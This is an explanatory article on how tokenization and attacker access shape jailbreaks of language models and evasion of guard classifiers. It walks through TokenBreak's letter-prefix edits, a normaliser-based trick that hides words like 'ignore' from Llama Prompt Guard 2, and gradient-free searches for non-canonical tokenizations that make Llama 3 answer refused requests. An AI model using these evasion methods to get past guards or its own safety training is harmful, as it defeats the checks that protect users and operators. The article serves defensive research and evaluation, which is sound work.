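# How attacks on language models depend on the tokenizer and on the attacker's level of access

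## How text becomes tokens and what an attacker can see

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list more than thirty jailbreak methods published since 2023. They tested thirteen of them on ten models dated 2023 to 2025. Results varied widely between models. One method, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded in 97% of attempts against Meta's Llama 3 8B and in none against OpenAI's o1-mini.

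Xu and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to better safety training in newer models, which is surely part of the explanation. But LLM-Adaptive also succeeded in 95% of attempts against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and the results across the ten models suggest that openness may matter too. Five of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The method succeeded in at least 91% of attempts against each of these. Of the five closed models, only the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did as badly, and the method succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer against the other four. Ten models are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of safety training. Still, whether an attack works also depends on how the model splits text into tokens and how much of the model the attacker can access.

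### One sentence on its way to a reply

A token is a chunk of text (a word, part of a word, or a byte) that a model handles as one numbered unit. The tokenizer is a program, separate from the neural network, that turns a string into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers normally choose the tokenizer before they train the network. Changing it later means retraining, because the network receives text only as token numbers.

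Hugging Face makes software that many developers use to run open models. Its course page *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows how three tokenizers process the sentence "Hello, how are  you?", which has a deliberate double space before "you".

The process starts with normalisation, which cleans up the text before tokenization, though some tokenizers skip it. The tokenizer for the "uncased" version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that developers use mostly to classify text, removes capitals and accents, so "Héllò hôw are ü?" becomes "hello how are u?". Other normalisers merge variant Unicode forms of the same letter. Hugging Face's *Components* lists four standard Unicode schemes, along with simpler tools such as a lowercaser.

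Next the tokenizer splits the text into word-like pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits on spaces and punctuation and discards all the spaces, including the extra one, which leaves six pieces (Hello / , / how / are / you / ?). The tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, attaches each space to the word after it and keeps the extra space as a separate piece, which makes seven. The tokenizer of T5, another Google model, splits only on spaces, so it produces four pieces, with the comma attached to "Hello" and the question mark to "you".

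The tokenization algorithm itself then works inside those pieces, splitting rarer words into parts. GPT-2's vocabulary contains each of the sentence's seven pieces whole, so the sentence becomes the numbers 15496, 11, 703, 389, 220, 345 and 30. Each number points to a row in a table of embeddings, which are vectors that the network learned in training. In the smallest GPT-2, each row holds 768 values. The rest of the network works with these vectors and does not receive the spelling of the words.

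The network's layers transform the seven vectors and end by giving each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The logarithm of p_i is the token's log-probability, which some APIs (the interfaces through which other programs call a model) return along with the text. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

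### Three ways to cut a word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units. Training starts from single characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a corpus into a new symbol and records the merges in order. In the paper's toy example, a dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yields four merges: r with the end-of-word mark, l with o, lo with w, and e with the word-final r. To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes low + er.

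WordPiece, BERT's algorithm, also builds its vocabulary from merges but does not need the list of merges to tokenize text. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the rest, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. WordPiece also chooses its merges differently. It divides a pair's frequency by the product of its parts' frequencies, which favours pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* gives an example using a tiny corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs". BPE first merges u and g, the most common pair, with 20 occurrences. WordPiece first merges g and s, which occur together only 5 times but score 0.050, compared with 0.028 for u and g.

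Unigram comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, and works in the opposite direction. Training starts with a vocabulary that is far too large, gives each entry x a probability p(x), and repeatedly drops the entries whose removal least harms the fit to the corpus. The probability of a segmentation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x_1, …, x_M) = p(x_1) · p(x_2) · … · p(x_M)

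The tokenizer returns the segmentation with the highest product, which it finds with the Viterbi algorithm, a method that avoids trying every possibility.

A made-up vocabulary can illustrate the differences. Suppose it contains the letters of "together" plus the entries "th", "the", "to", "ge", "get", "er", "her" and "toget", which BPE learned as merges in that order, and that the Unigram probabilities are 0.05 for "the", 0.02 for "to", 0.005 for "her", 0.004 for "get", 0.00002 for "toget" and 0.001 for each of the others.

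| Algorithm | Tokens for "together" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | to / ge / the / r | The early merges "th" and "the" use up the t that "get" would need |
| WordPiece | toget / her | "toget" is the longest entry that matches the start |
| Unigram | to / get / her | Its product is 4 × 10⁻⁷, against 1 × 10⁻⁷ for toget / her and 1 × 10⁻⁹ for BPE's cut |

A program that searches for the token "her" finds it in the WordPiece and Unigram sequences but not in the BPE sequence, even though all three come from the same text and vocabulary. Real tokenizers also differ in vocabulary.

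Hugging Face lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 under BPE, T5, BigBird and Pegasus under Unigram, and the BERT family under WordPiece. So large chat models mostly use BPE, while the smaller models trained to classify text use a mix of tokenizers.

A model's tokenizer turns a given string into one sequence of tokens, called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary nearly always allows others. Kudo shows five ways to split "Hello World" with a single vocabulary. One is _Hell/o/_world, with the token numbers 13586, 137 and 255, and another is _H/ello/_world, with 320, 7363 and 255. All five decode to the same text, but Kudo notes that a translation model handles them "as completely different inputs". The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

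### Rare characters

A vocabulary built from characters has to leave some out, because Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's writing, contains more than 130,000. Computers store characters as bytes, mostly in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. Only 256 different bytes exist, so a tokenizer whose vocabulary includes every byte can represent any text. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, sort the main model families by how they do this.

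Byte-level tokenizers merge bytes, so a token can be any run of bytes, including one that ends partway through a character. One OpenAI vocabulary splits the Devanagari letter अ (bytes E0 A4 85) into one token for E0 A4 and another for 85. As of 2025, OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen models up to Qwen3, Llama 3, Cohere's R models, OLMo and Phi-4 used byte-level tokenizers.

In byte-fallback tokenizers, ordinary tokens consist of whole characters, and single-byte tokens encode any character the vocabulary lacks. For example, Gemma 3's tokenizer uses three single-byte tokens to encode an Old Church Slavonic letter that occurs in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 1 to 3, Mistral, Mixtral, and Llama 1 and 2 all use byte fallback. Meta switched to the byte-level method with Llama 3, which uses a vocabulary derived from OpenAI's.

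Older tokenizers replaced any character they lacked with a single "unknown" token, which destroyed the information. Both byte methods preserve the character as a few uncommon tokens. This helps Sanskrit speakers, but it also lets an attacker feed the model any Unicode character, unless normalisation removes it first.

### Special tokens, refusal training and guards

The tokenizer also adds special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure instead of standing for ordinary text. BERT's tokenizer puts one at the start of the input and one after each passage. Chat models have special tokens that mark the start and end of the user's turn, and the serving software puts them around each message according to a fixed chat template. These markers are the model's main evidence of who wrote what, so an attacker has a reason to forge them.

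Refusal training happens on such sequences. In its simplest form, developers collect requests with the responses they want, tokenize both, and adjust the weights to raise the sum

Σ_n log P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

where x is the tokenized request and y_n the n-th token of the desired response. Kudo's translation models learn from an objective of the same form. The string that a person typed appears nowhere in it. What training strengthens is a link between refusals and certain token sequences, and in ordinary training data those are the canonical ones.

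Some of this must carry over to sequences outside the training data, because models also refuse requests that they never saw word for word in training. How much carries over has to be tested, but Kudo's results give a reason to doubt that all of it does. Translation models handled unfamiliar kinds of text better after training on several randomly sampled segmentations of each sentence. The extra segmentations would not have helped if one had taught the models everything about the others.

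Besides refusal training, many services use a guard, a separate classifier that screens the target model's prompts or replies. The target is the model whose behaviour the attacker wants to change. A guard's effectiveness can vary widely between attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B as the target, the guard LlamaGuard eliminated 99% of the successes of the LLM-Adaptive attack but only 21% of those of ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation.

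The guard often has its own tokenizer, so the same string becomes two token sequences. If the guard is an uncased BERT and the target is Llama 3, the guard receives the accented greeting from earlier as "hello how are u?", while the target receives it with every accent intact. Here normalisation happens to help the guard. But any such difference gives an attacker a reason to look for a string that the guard's tokenizer splits into harmless-looking tokens and that the target still interprets correctly.

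### What the attacker holds

Xu and colleagues divide attackers into two classes. Their black-box attacker can send inputs to a model's API, observe the responses and adapt, perhaps practising on a surrogate model. Their white-box attacker has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. A gradient gives how fast, and in which direction, an output would change if the input numbers changed slightly, and an attacker can use it to search for effective prompts. This division is common, but it is too coarse for hosted models, whose providers often release more than text but less than the weights, so it helps to list the permissions one by one.

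| Permission | What it gives the attacker | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole network, hence gradients and all logits, with free choice of input tokens | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Logits or log-probabilities | A numerical measure of how close the model came to a given reply | Users of APIs that return them |
| Fine-tuning | An altered copy of the model, sometimes with a reported training loss | Customers of a fine-tuning service |
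| Raw token input | Choice of the token sequence as well as the text | Users of servers that accept token numbers |
| The tokenizer | Advance knowledge of how the model will cut a string | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Replies | Text, including refusals | Every user |

White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and everything that can be computed from them. Text-only access means the attacker can only send text and read replies. Grey-box access is anything in between, where the attacker has partial information or control beyond text, such as log-probabilities, a training loss or a known tokenizer.

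A provider can grant or withhold most of the permissions independently, so these names are misleading if read as steps on a single scale. A closed model may come with a fine-tuning service but no log-probabilities, or the reverse. OpenAI does not release the weights of its main models but has published vocabularies in its tiktoken library, so an attacker can work out exactly how a model that uses one of them will split a prompt. Firestone and colleagues discuss a proposal that providers forbid customers to tokenize their own texts and require well-formed UTF-8. A provider could block raw token input in this way and still return log-probabilities.

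One common case fits the ladder of access levels poorly. A company rents out an open-weight model such as Llama 3 through a chat window that accepts only text. An attacker can download the same weights, use gradients to search for an attack, and paste the result into the window. If the attack is a string of odd characters, it reaches the model intact, because the company's tokenizer splits it into the same tokens as the attacker's copy did. If it relies on an unusual token sequence for an ordinary sentence, that sequence is lost, because the server receives only the sentence and tokenizes it canonically. The company may also have added a guard that the attacker's copy lacks.

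Transfer means reusing an attack found on one model against another. Here the two models were meant to be identical, but usually they differ. Xu and colleagues built prompts on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, and tried them on three others. LLM-Adaptive transferred best, with an average success rate of 43%, a little under half its rate on the source models. Their overview lists this method under black-box access with a surrogate, but their discussion of its cost describes a white-box method.

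### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. "Attempt" needs care. In most studies it means one harmful request from a benchmark, however many responses the attacker drew for it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition, for n requests and up to K responses to each, as

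ASR = (1/n) · (number of requests for which at least one of the K responses passes the judge)

so the rate depends on K. If each response has an independent probability p of passing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 this is 1% for one response and about 60% for ninety.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat that gave two attacks different numbers of attempts. An attack named Generation Exploitation had scored 0.89, and GCG, a gradient search for suffixes, had scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, drawn under various sampling settings, while GCG got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also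 sent 160 requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each at temperature 2.0, and their judge counted 83% of the requests as successes. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of seventeen jailbreaks had reached 88% under a slightly different judge.

Changing the judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. The success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. Many of the supposed successes were false. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the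 request back into English.

No conversion factor exists between a lenient judge's success rates and a strict one's. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested science fiction, the classifier that had given translation attacks high success rates counted no successes, while the Qwen3 judge counted 37.3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues show what a judge's errors do to the figure. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected result for one response per request is

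E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If two models have the same true rate of 0.5 and a judge is right 80% of the time on both, their measured rates can still differ. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.9 and 0.3 on one model, its measured rate is 0.60. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, its measured rate is 0.46.

Errors of this size are realistic. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, had a false positive rate of 5.8% on a set of 400, so an attack that never worked could still appear to succeed about 6% of the time. The team that built JADES also created that set, which may have biased the result in its favor, but JADES also scored best on the other set. The judge from JailbreakBench did much worse on the harder set, which contained no outright refusals. Its precision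 was 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it counted as successful attacks were failures according to the human labels.

The judge's errors also vary by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that gibberish suffixes may make a model give rambling, invented answers, which common judges tend to mistake for compliance. Such an attack would then score higher than it should, even when the model and judge stay the same. The remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, but jailbreak studies rarely do this.

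## TokenBreak and the choice of tokenizer in text classifiers

Attacks on a guard are easier to score than attacks on the target model, because a guard returns a label and no judge has to assess a reply. The attack works on the guard if a small edit to a harmful prompt changes its label from "malicious" to "benign". Showing that the edited prompt still works on the target requires separate evidence.

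In June 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer published TokenBreak, an attack that hides a word from a guard by putting a letter in front of it. The researchers found it while working on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that overrides the instructions a model received from its developer or user. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) report that changing "instructions" to "finstructions" got a prompt past a guard, while the target model responded as before. They then automated the edit and tried it on many classifiers from Hugging Face's public collection, including detectors of toxic comments and spam. It fooled some and not others, and the resistant ones all used a Unigram tokenizer.

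*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) describes how to evade hate-speech classifiers by inserting or deleting spaces. Some of those classifiers took whole words as input, so deleting every space turned a comment into one unknown word. Subword tokenizers removed that weakness, since they can always split an unfamiliar string into familiar pieces, but those pieces may not include the one the classifier learned to react to.

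### How one letter hides a word

Suppose a spam filter has learned to react to the token "spam", and a spammer writes "aspam". The vocabulary contains the letters a, s, p and m, plus "as", "am", "pam" and "spam", which BPE learned as merges in that order. The Unigram probabilities are 0.01 for "a" and for "as", 0.00001 for "pam", and 0.001 for every other token. BPE, WordPiece and Unigram all keep "spam" whole when it stands alone.

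| Algorithm | Tokens for "aspam" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | as / pam | The merge of a and s comes first and uses up the s that "spam" needs |
| WordPiece | as / pam | "as" is the longest entry that matches the start |
| Unigram | a / spam | Its product is 10⁻⁵, against 10⁻⁷ for as / pam |

With BPE or WordPiece, the filter receives two tokens that are not associated with spam. Unigram keeps the incriminating token because the segmentation that contains it is 100 times as probable as the alternative. HiddenLayer's example "finstructions" shows the same pattern. BPE split it into fin / struct / ions and WordPiece into fins / truct / ions, while Unigram kept "instruction" as a single token.

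However, an extra letter in front of a word should break it more often under WordPiece than under BPE. WordPiece splits a word from its beginning, while BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them, although Evans and colleagues describe both as splitting from the beginning. If the toy tokenizer had learned "as" last instead of first, it would have assembled "spam" before it got to "as" and returned a / spam. WordPiece would still return as / pam.

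Unigram's protection is conditional too. It keeps the keyword only as long as

P(a) · P(spam) > P(as) · P(pam)

and nothing in the algorithm guarantees this. If the training corpus were full of people named Pam, in lower case, P(pam) might be 0.01. The product for as / pam would then be 10⁻⁴, ten times that of a / spam, and the keyword would disappear. An attacker who wants to fool a Unigram tokenizer therefore has to find neighbouring letters that combine with part of the keyword into more probable tokens. One arbitrary letter will seldom do that, but a well-chosen word might.

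Unlike the tokenizer in the toy case, many tokenizers have separate entries for a word with a space before it and for the same letters without one. The "spam" in "aspam" may then have a different number from the ordinary "spam", and the filter must have learned to react to both.

The target model often uses BPE, so it also receives fragments. But it is usually much larger than the guard and has trained on far more text, including text with typos. Fragments alone do little harm to such a model. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance when its input was split into tokens at random. That experiment left the text itself unchanged, so it did not test the effect of the added letter, but people and large models both cope well with typos.

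### Nine classifiers

The HiddenLayer team tested nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks (detecting prompt injection, toxicity and spam) and three tokenization algorithms, with 1,000 samples each.

| Tokenizer | Success rates against its three classifiers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 2.09%, 4.28%, 25.26% | 10.54% |
| WordPiece | 11.90%, 78.93%, 76.05% | 55.63% |
| Unigram | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

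Since 2.09% of 1,000 is not a whole number, the rates were presumably shares of the samples that each classifier had caught before the edit.

The averages follow the order that the toy case predicts, but results vary a lot within each row. The most vulnerable BPE classifier missed about twelve times as large a share as the least vulnerable one, and it did worse than the best WordPiece classifier. The BPE classifiers share an algorithm, so something else also matters a great deal, perhaps the task, the training data or the number of suspicious words in a typical sample. A long injection prompt, for example, usually contains several clues, and hiding one leaves the rest.

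This variation also makes some of HiddenLayer's later wording look too strong. Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, writes that a prompt with two altered words will be "almost impossible to flag" for classifiers not trained on such edits. That may be true of the particular prompt, but as a general rule it fits badly with the 2025 results, in which four of the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers still caught about three quarters or more of the altered samples.

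The table also doesn't show whether the target still understands the altered text, since it counts a success whenever the classifier misses an altered sample. On that question, Evans and colleagues report three prompts that they sent through a BPE guard to a target model. The guard caught all three originals and missed all three altered versions, and the target handled both versions in the same way. None of the three led to a harmful output or action. This is thin evidence that the target still understands altered text, although the claim is plausible for a light edit. With spam and toxic comments, the target is a human reader, who can easily read past a stray letter.

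### Is Unigram safe?

Evans and colleagues recommend choosing guards with Unigram tokenizers. They add that a buyer can identify the tokenizer from the model family. BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT use WordPiece, and RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from Meta, uses BPE. Microsoft's DeBERTa-v2 and v3 use Unigram. In the team's tests, DistilBERT classifiers were always vulnerable and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 classifiers never were.

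The zeros are reliable for the three Unigram classifiers tested and for this edit. But each cell of the experiment contains a single model, and the tokenizer varies with the model family. DeBERTa differs from BERT in architecture and pre-training as well as tokenizer, so any of these could explain its resistance. The attack also only adds letters in front of words, which is where Unigram has its clearest advantage over an algorithm that fixes its choice of token at the start of a word before processing the rest.

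HiddenLayer's own defence gives some evidence on this point. It puts a Unigram tokenizer in front of a vulnerable guard, which doesn't need to be retrained. The Unigram tokenizer splits the text, and the guard's own tokenizer then converts the pieces into token numbers that the network knows. In the toy case, the Unigram tokenizer splits "aspam" into "a" and "spam", and the BPE tokenizer encodes "spam" separately, which restores the token that the filter reacts to. Across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, the defence reduced the attack's mean success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%.

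That reduction of more than 60% is useful, but the result is still far from zero. If Unigram's way of splitting words fully explained the DeBERTa models' perfect score, giving the other models the same splits should have brought them close to it. Some of the gap may come from the translation, because the guard's tokenizer can split a Unigram piece again if the piece isn't in its vocabulary, and the rest would have to come from the models themselves.

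In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on language models by varying only the tokenizer. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data mixture and starting weights, each with a different existing tokenizer, and measured how much accuracy each lost when questions contained realistic errors. On English text with typos, scanning errors, odd spacing and look-alike letters, the model with XGLM's Unigram tokenizer lost 12% of its accuracy. The model with multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer lost 18%, and those with BPE tokenizers lost between 11% and 19%.

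Unigram did fairly well, but one BPE tokenizer did slightly better. TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer that looks ahead and revises a split before finalizing it, had the smallest loss, at 10%. This suggests that considering alternative splits helps a little, as in the toy case. However, the benchmark used natural errors, and an attacker who picks the worst letter to change in each word could produce larger differences. The models also answered multiple-choice questions rather than classifying prompts.

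*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) comes closer to the setting of a guard. Shire and Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT, which uses a WordPiece tokenizer, and DeBERTa-v3, which uses Unigram, on the same 27,093 examples of attacks and harmless prompts. On 405 attacks with disguised characters, such as digits in place of letters, DistilBERT caught 98.8% and DeBERTa-v3 caught 98.7%. This shows that suitable training can make a WordPiece guard as good as a Unigram guard at spotting altered words. However, the training data already contained disguises of the same types, so the test does not show how either model would do against unfamiliar ones. Even a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs caught 96.5%, which supports the idea that attack prompts contain clues other than the disguised ones.

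DeBERTa-v3 did better than DistilBERT on attacks phrased in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.96 compared with 0.89. DistilBERT detected fewer than half of the programming attacks. The nine-classifier test cannot separate differences of this kind between model families from the effect of the tokenizer.

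Training can also make a large difference between guards that share a tokenizer. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried twelve kinds of character edits, most of them Unicode tricks, on two versions of a ProtectAI guard, both fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3-base. The edits got injection prompts past the first version 77.32% of the time and past the second 20.26% of the time, so DeBERTa-v3 guards are not generally immune to character edits.

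### Tokenization Confusion

The most direct counterexample to HiddenLayer's rule appeared in the same month as TokenBreak. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) attacked the larger of Meta's two Llama Prompt Guard 2 models, which are small open-weight classifiers that label prompts "benign" or "malicious". Both models belong to the DeBERTa family, and the larger one uses a Unigram tokenizer, so by HiddenLayer's rule it should have been a good choice.

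Chester, a security engineer at SpecterOps, began with a plain injection prompt, which the guard labelled malicious with 99.7% confidence. When Chester put hyphens inside the key words of a similar prompt, the guard labelled it benign with 98.9% confidence. The hyphens broke the words into meaningless pieces. OpenAI's much larger o3 could put the pieces back together, but Chester expected operators to use the guard mainly with smaller models, and so next looked for a prompt in which every word stayed readable.

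The guard could be attacked through its normaliser, which reduces runs of spaces to one, merges variant Unicode characters, and then deletes the remaining spaces, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". The Unigram tokenizer then has to find the word boundaries again by comparing probabilities, and it makes mistakes even on ordinary text. In one of Chester's prompts, it split "and refuse" into "andre" and "fuse", and "in any" into "ina" and "ny".

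An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. Chester's simplest illustration puts "ass" before "ignore". With the space gone, the tokenizer receives "assignore" and returns assign / ore, because

P(assign) · P(ore) > P(ass) · P(ignore)

This is the same as the Pam problem, except with a whole neighbouring word in place of one letter. The Qwen models' BPE tokenizer splits text into words before it merges anything, so the target receives "ignore" intact.

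To find out which words to hide, Chester ran the guard on a local machine with a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to the label. In a typical injection prompt, most of the contribution came from "previous" and "instruction". A short script then placed each entry in the guard's vocabulary before a chosen keyword and kept the entries that removed the keyword from the token sequence. Some of these were word endings, so Chester looked for ordinary words that ended in them. The guard labeled one finished prompt benign with 82% confidence and another with 99%. Qwen 2.5 treated the first as an instruction it had to follow.

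These are single examples. Chester gives no success rate and says there is no formula for prompts that both fool the guard and reliably make sense to the target. One counterexample still refutes the claim that a Unigram tokenizer makes a guard safe. It does not show that Unigram is worse than BPE, because the normaliser created the weakness. A BPE tokenizer behind the same normaliser would also have to split "assignore", and a Unigram tokenizer that respected the spaces would never have joined the two words.

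Meta probably designed the normaliser as a defence. In the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the company explains that it modified the tokenizer to resist attacks such as "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". Deleting spaces helps against someone who writes "s p a m", because it restores the original word. But it also joins keywords to the words around them, and it leaves hyphens in place. Meta also warns in the card that attackers may develop methods aimed specifically at the guard.

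Prompt Guard 2 misses many attacks that don't exploit the tokenizer. On Meta's private benchmark, the larger model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model caught 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% of attacks on three public benchmarks of injections in emails, tables and other material that AI agents read. At the default threshold, Shire and Kim measured detection rates of 36.9% on ordinary attacks and 32.4% on disguised ones. Some of the missed attacks are outside the model's scope, because Meta designed it to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions. Chester's prompts are still informative, because the guard had given high malicious scores to the versions without the added words.

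### Two kinds of mismatch

TokenBreak and Chester's attack both produce a string that the guard and the target interpret differently, but for different reasons. When TokenBreak succeeds against a RoBERTa guard in front of a BPE chat model, the two tokenizers may split the altered word in much the same way, but the large chat model recovers the meaning from the fragments and the small guard does not. In Chester's attack, the difference comes from the tokenizers, because the guard's tokenizer destroys a word that the target's keeps whole.

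Giving the guard the target's tokenizer and normaliser would defeat Chester's trick, because the guard would receive "ignore" whole whenever the target did. TokenBreak could still work, because a small network may not connect fin / struct / ions with "instructions" even when the target receives the same tokens. Fixing that requires training the guard on altered words or using a larger one. Switching the guard to a Unigram tokenizer helps with added letters but can make its token splits differ more from a BPE target's.

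The attacks also need different access. TokenBreak can work through trial and error if the attacker can tell whether the guard has blocked a prompt, and an attacker who knows the guard's model family can tell in advance whether it is worth trying. Chester had white-box access to the guard but sent the target only text. An attacker can prepare for a closed guard by practising on an open one. Evans and colleagues report that altered prompts can transfer between classifiers because most of them react to the same words. Hackett and colleagues used ProtectAI's open guard to find which words in a prompt mattered most, then replaced such words in prompts for Microsoft's closed Azure Prompt Shield. This raised the success rate of TextFooler, a method that swaps words for near-synonyms, from 63.03% to 72.06% on injection prompts.

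### Newer guards

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated HiddenLayer's test of nine classifiers, and Yeung's 2026 article adds no new success rates. Liu compares fifteen detectors, from DeBERTa-v3 models from 2023 to several from 2025 and 2026 built on Qwen3 or on ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT. Qwen3 and ModernBERT both use BPE, so by HiddenLayer's rule the field is moving towards the more vulnerable tokenizers. But a Qwen3-based guard protecting a Qwen3 target splits text much as the target does, which should help against Chester's method.

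Neither prediction has been tested directly. Liu used only the fixed attacks that come with the benchmarks, and Hackett and colleagues included only one ModernBERT guard, from the company Vijil. Character edits got injection prompts past it 87.95% of the time, the highest rate for any of their six guards, but with only one such model, the effects of the tokenizer and the training again can't be separated.

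Shire and Kim's results suggest that adding words with extra letters to a guard's training data would help it catch similar prompts. Liu's results suggest that the benefit may not extend far beyond those prompts. One detector, PIGuard, was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a public collection, in the form of short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside the records that an agent's tools return, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with new ones.

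## Adversarial tokenization of unchanged text

TokenBreak adds a letter to a word, so anyone who reads the prompt can see the edit. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) attacked chat models by keeping the text of each harmful request the same and changing only how it was divided into tokens. With some of these divisions, Llama 3 answered requests it normally refuses.

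### Counting the tokenizations of a string

A non-canonical tokenization of a string is any sequence of vocabulary entries, other than the canonical one, that spells the string when joined. If the vocabulary contains every piece of "cat", the word has four tokenizations: cat, c / at, ca / t and c / a / t. Each of the two gaps between letters can be cut or left uncut, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and so up to 2^(n−1) tokenizations.

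Real vocabularies lack most of the possible pieces of a text, but the number of ways to tokenize it still grows exponentially with its length. BPE makes each longer token by merging two shorter ones, which stay in the vocabulary. Every longer token can therefore be kept whole or split in at least one way, so a prompt with m of them has at least 2^m tokenizations. A long sentence has about twenty such tokens, which gives more than a million tokenizations.

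Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into p / enguin. The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so peng / uin is another valid tokenization.

### Searching for a tokenization that works

The attacker picks a reply r and looks for the tokenization of the request x that makes this reply most probable:

v* = argmax P(r | q, v), over all tokenizations v of x

Here q is any text that comes before the request, and P is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of r in turn. The reply doesn't have to be a full answer. Geh and colleagues used short, compliant openings that mention the topic, assuming that a tokenization that makes one such opening likely also makes similar ones likely.

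Suppose a model had learned to refuse poems about penguins, and an attacker wants a reply that starts with "Here is a poem". The probability of this opening might be 0.001 when the request contains p / enguin, 0.002 with p / eng / uin, and 0.004 with peng / uin. The attacker keeps peng / uin and goes on to the next change.

There are too many tokenizations to try them all, and a similar maximisation problem is known to be NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The search therefore moves in small steps. At each step it scores tokenizations at distance 2 from the current one and moves to the best. The distance between two tokenizations is the number of tokens that must be inserted to turn one into the other, and deletions don't count. For example, changing p / enguin to peng / uin inserts two tokens, so the distance is 2.

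The number of these neighbours grows only with the square of the number of tokens. The search can still move far from the starting point in small steps, by undoing merges until only characters remain and then combining the characters differently. On a quiz of fifteen questions, the models' accuracy declined smoothly as the tokenization moved away from the canonical one, so a small change seldom makes a readable request unintelligible to the model.

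This kind of search can get stuck at a tokenization that beats its neighbours but is far from the best, although an attacker only needs one that works. The search got stuck more often when the researchers started from the canonical tokenization, so they started from a random one. They also scored only 128 randomly chosen neighbours per step to save computing time, so a fuller search might have produced a stronger attack.

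### Results on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2

The main test used AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and two smaller sets. For comparison, the team also ran three other attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a suffix, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to develop text that goes before and after the request, and FFA puts the request into fixed templates with a pretext, such as a science-fiction story. The models were small. The fifteen-question quiz used versions with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters.

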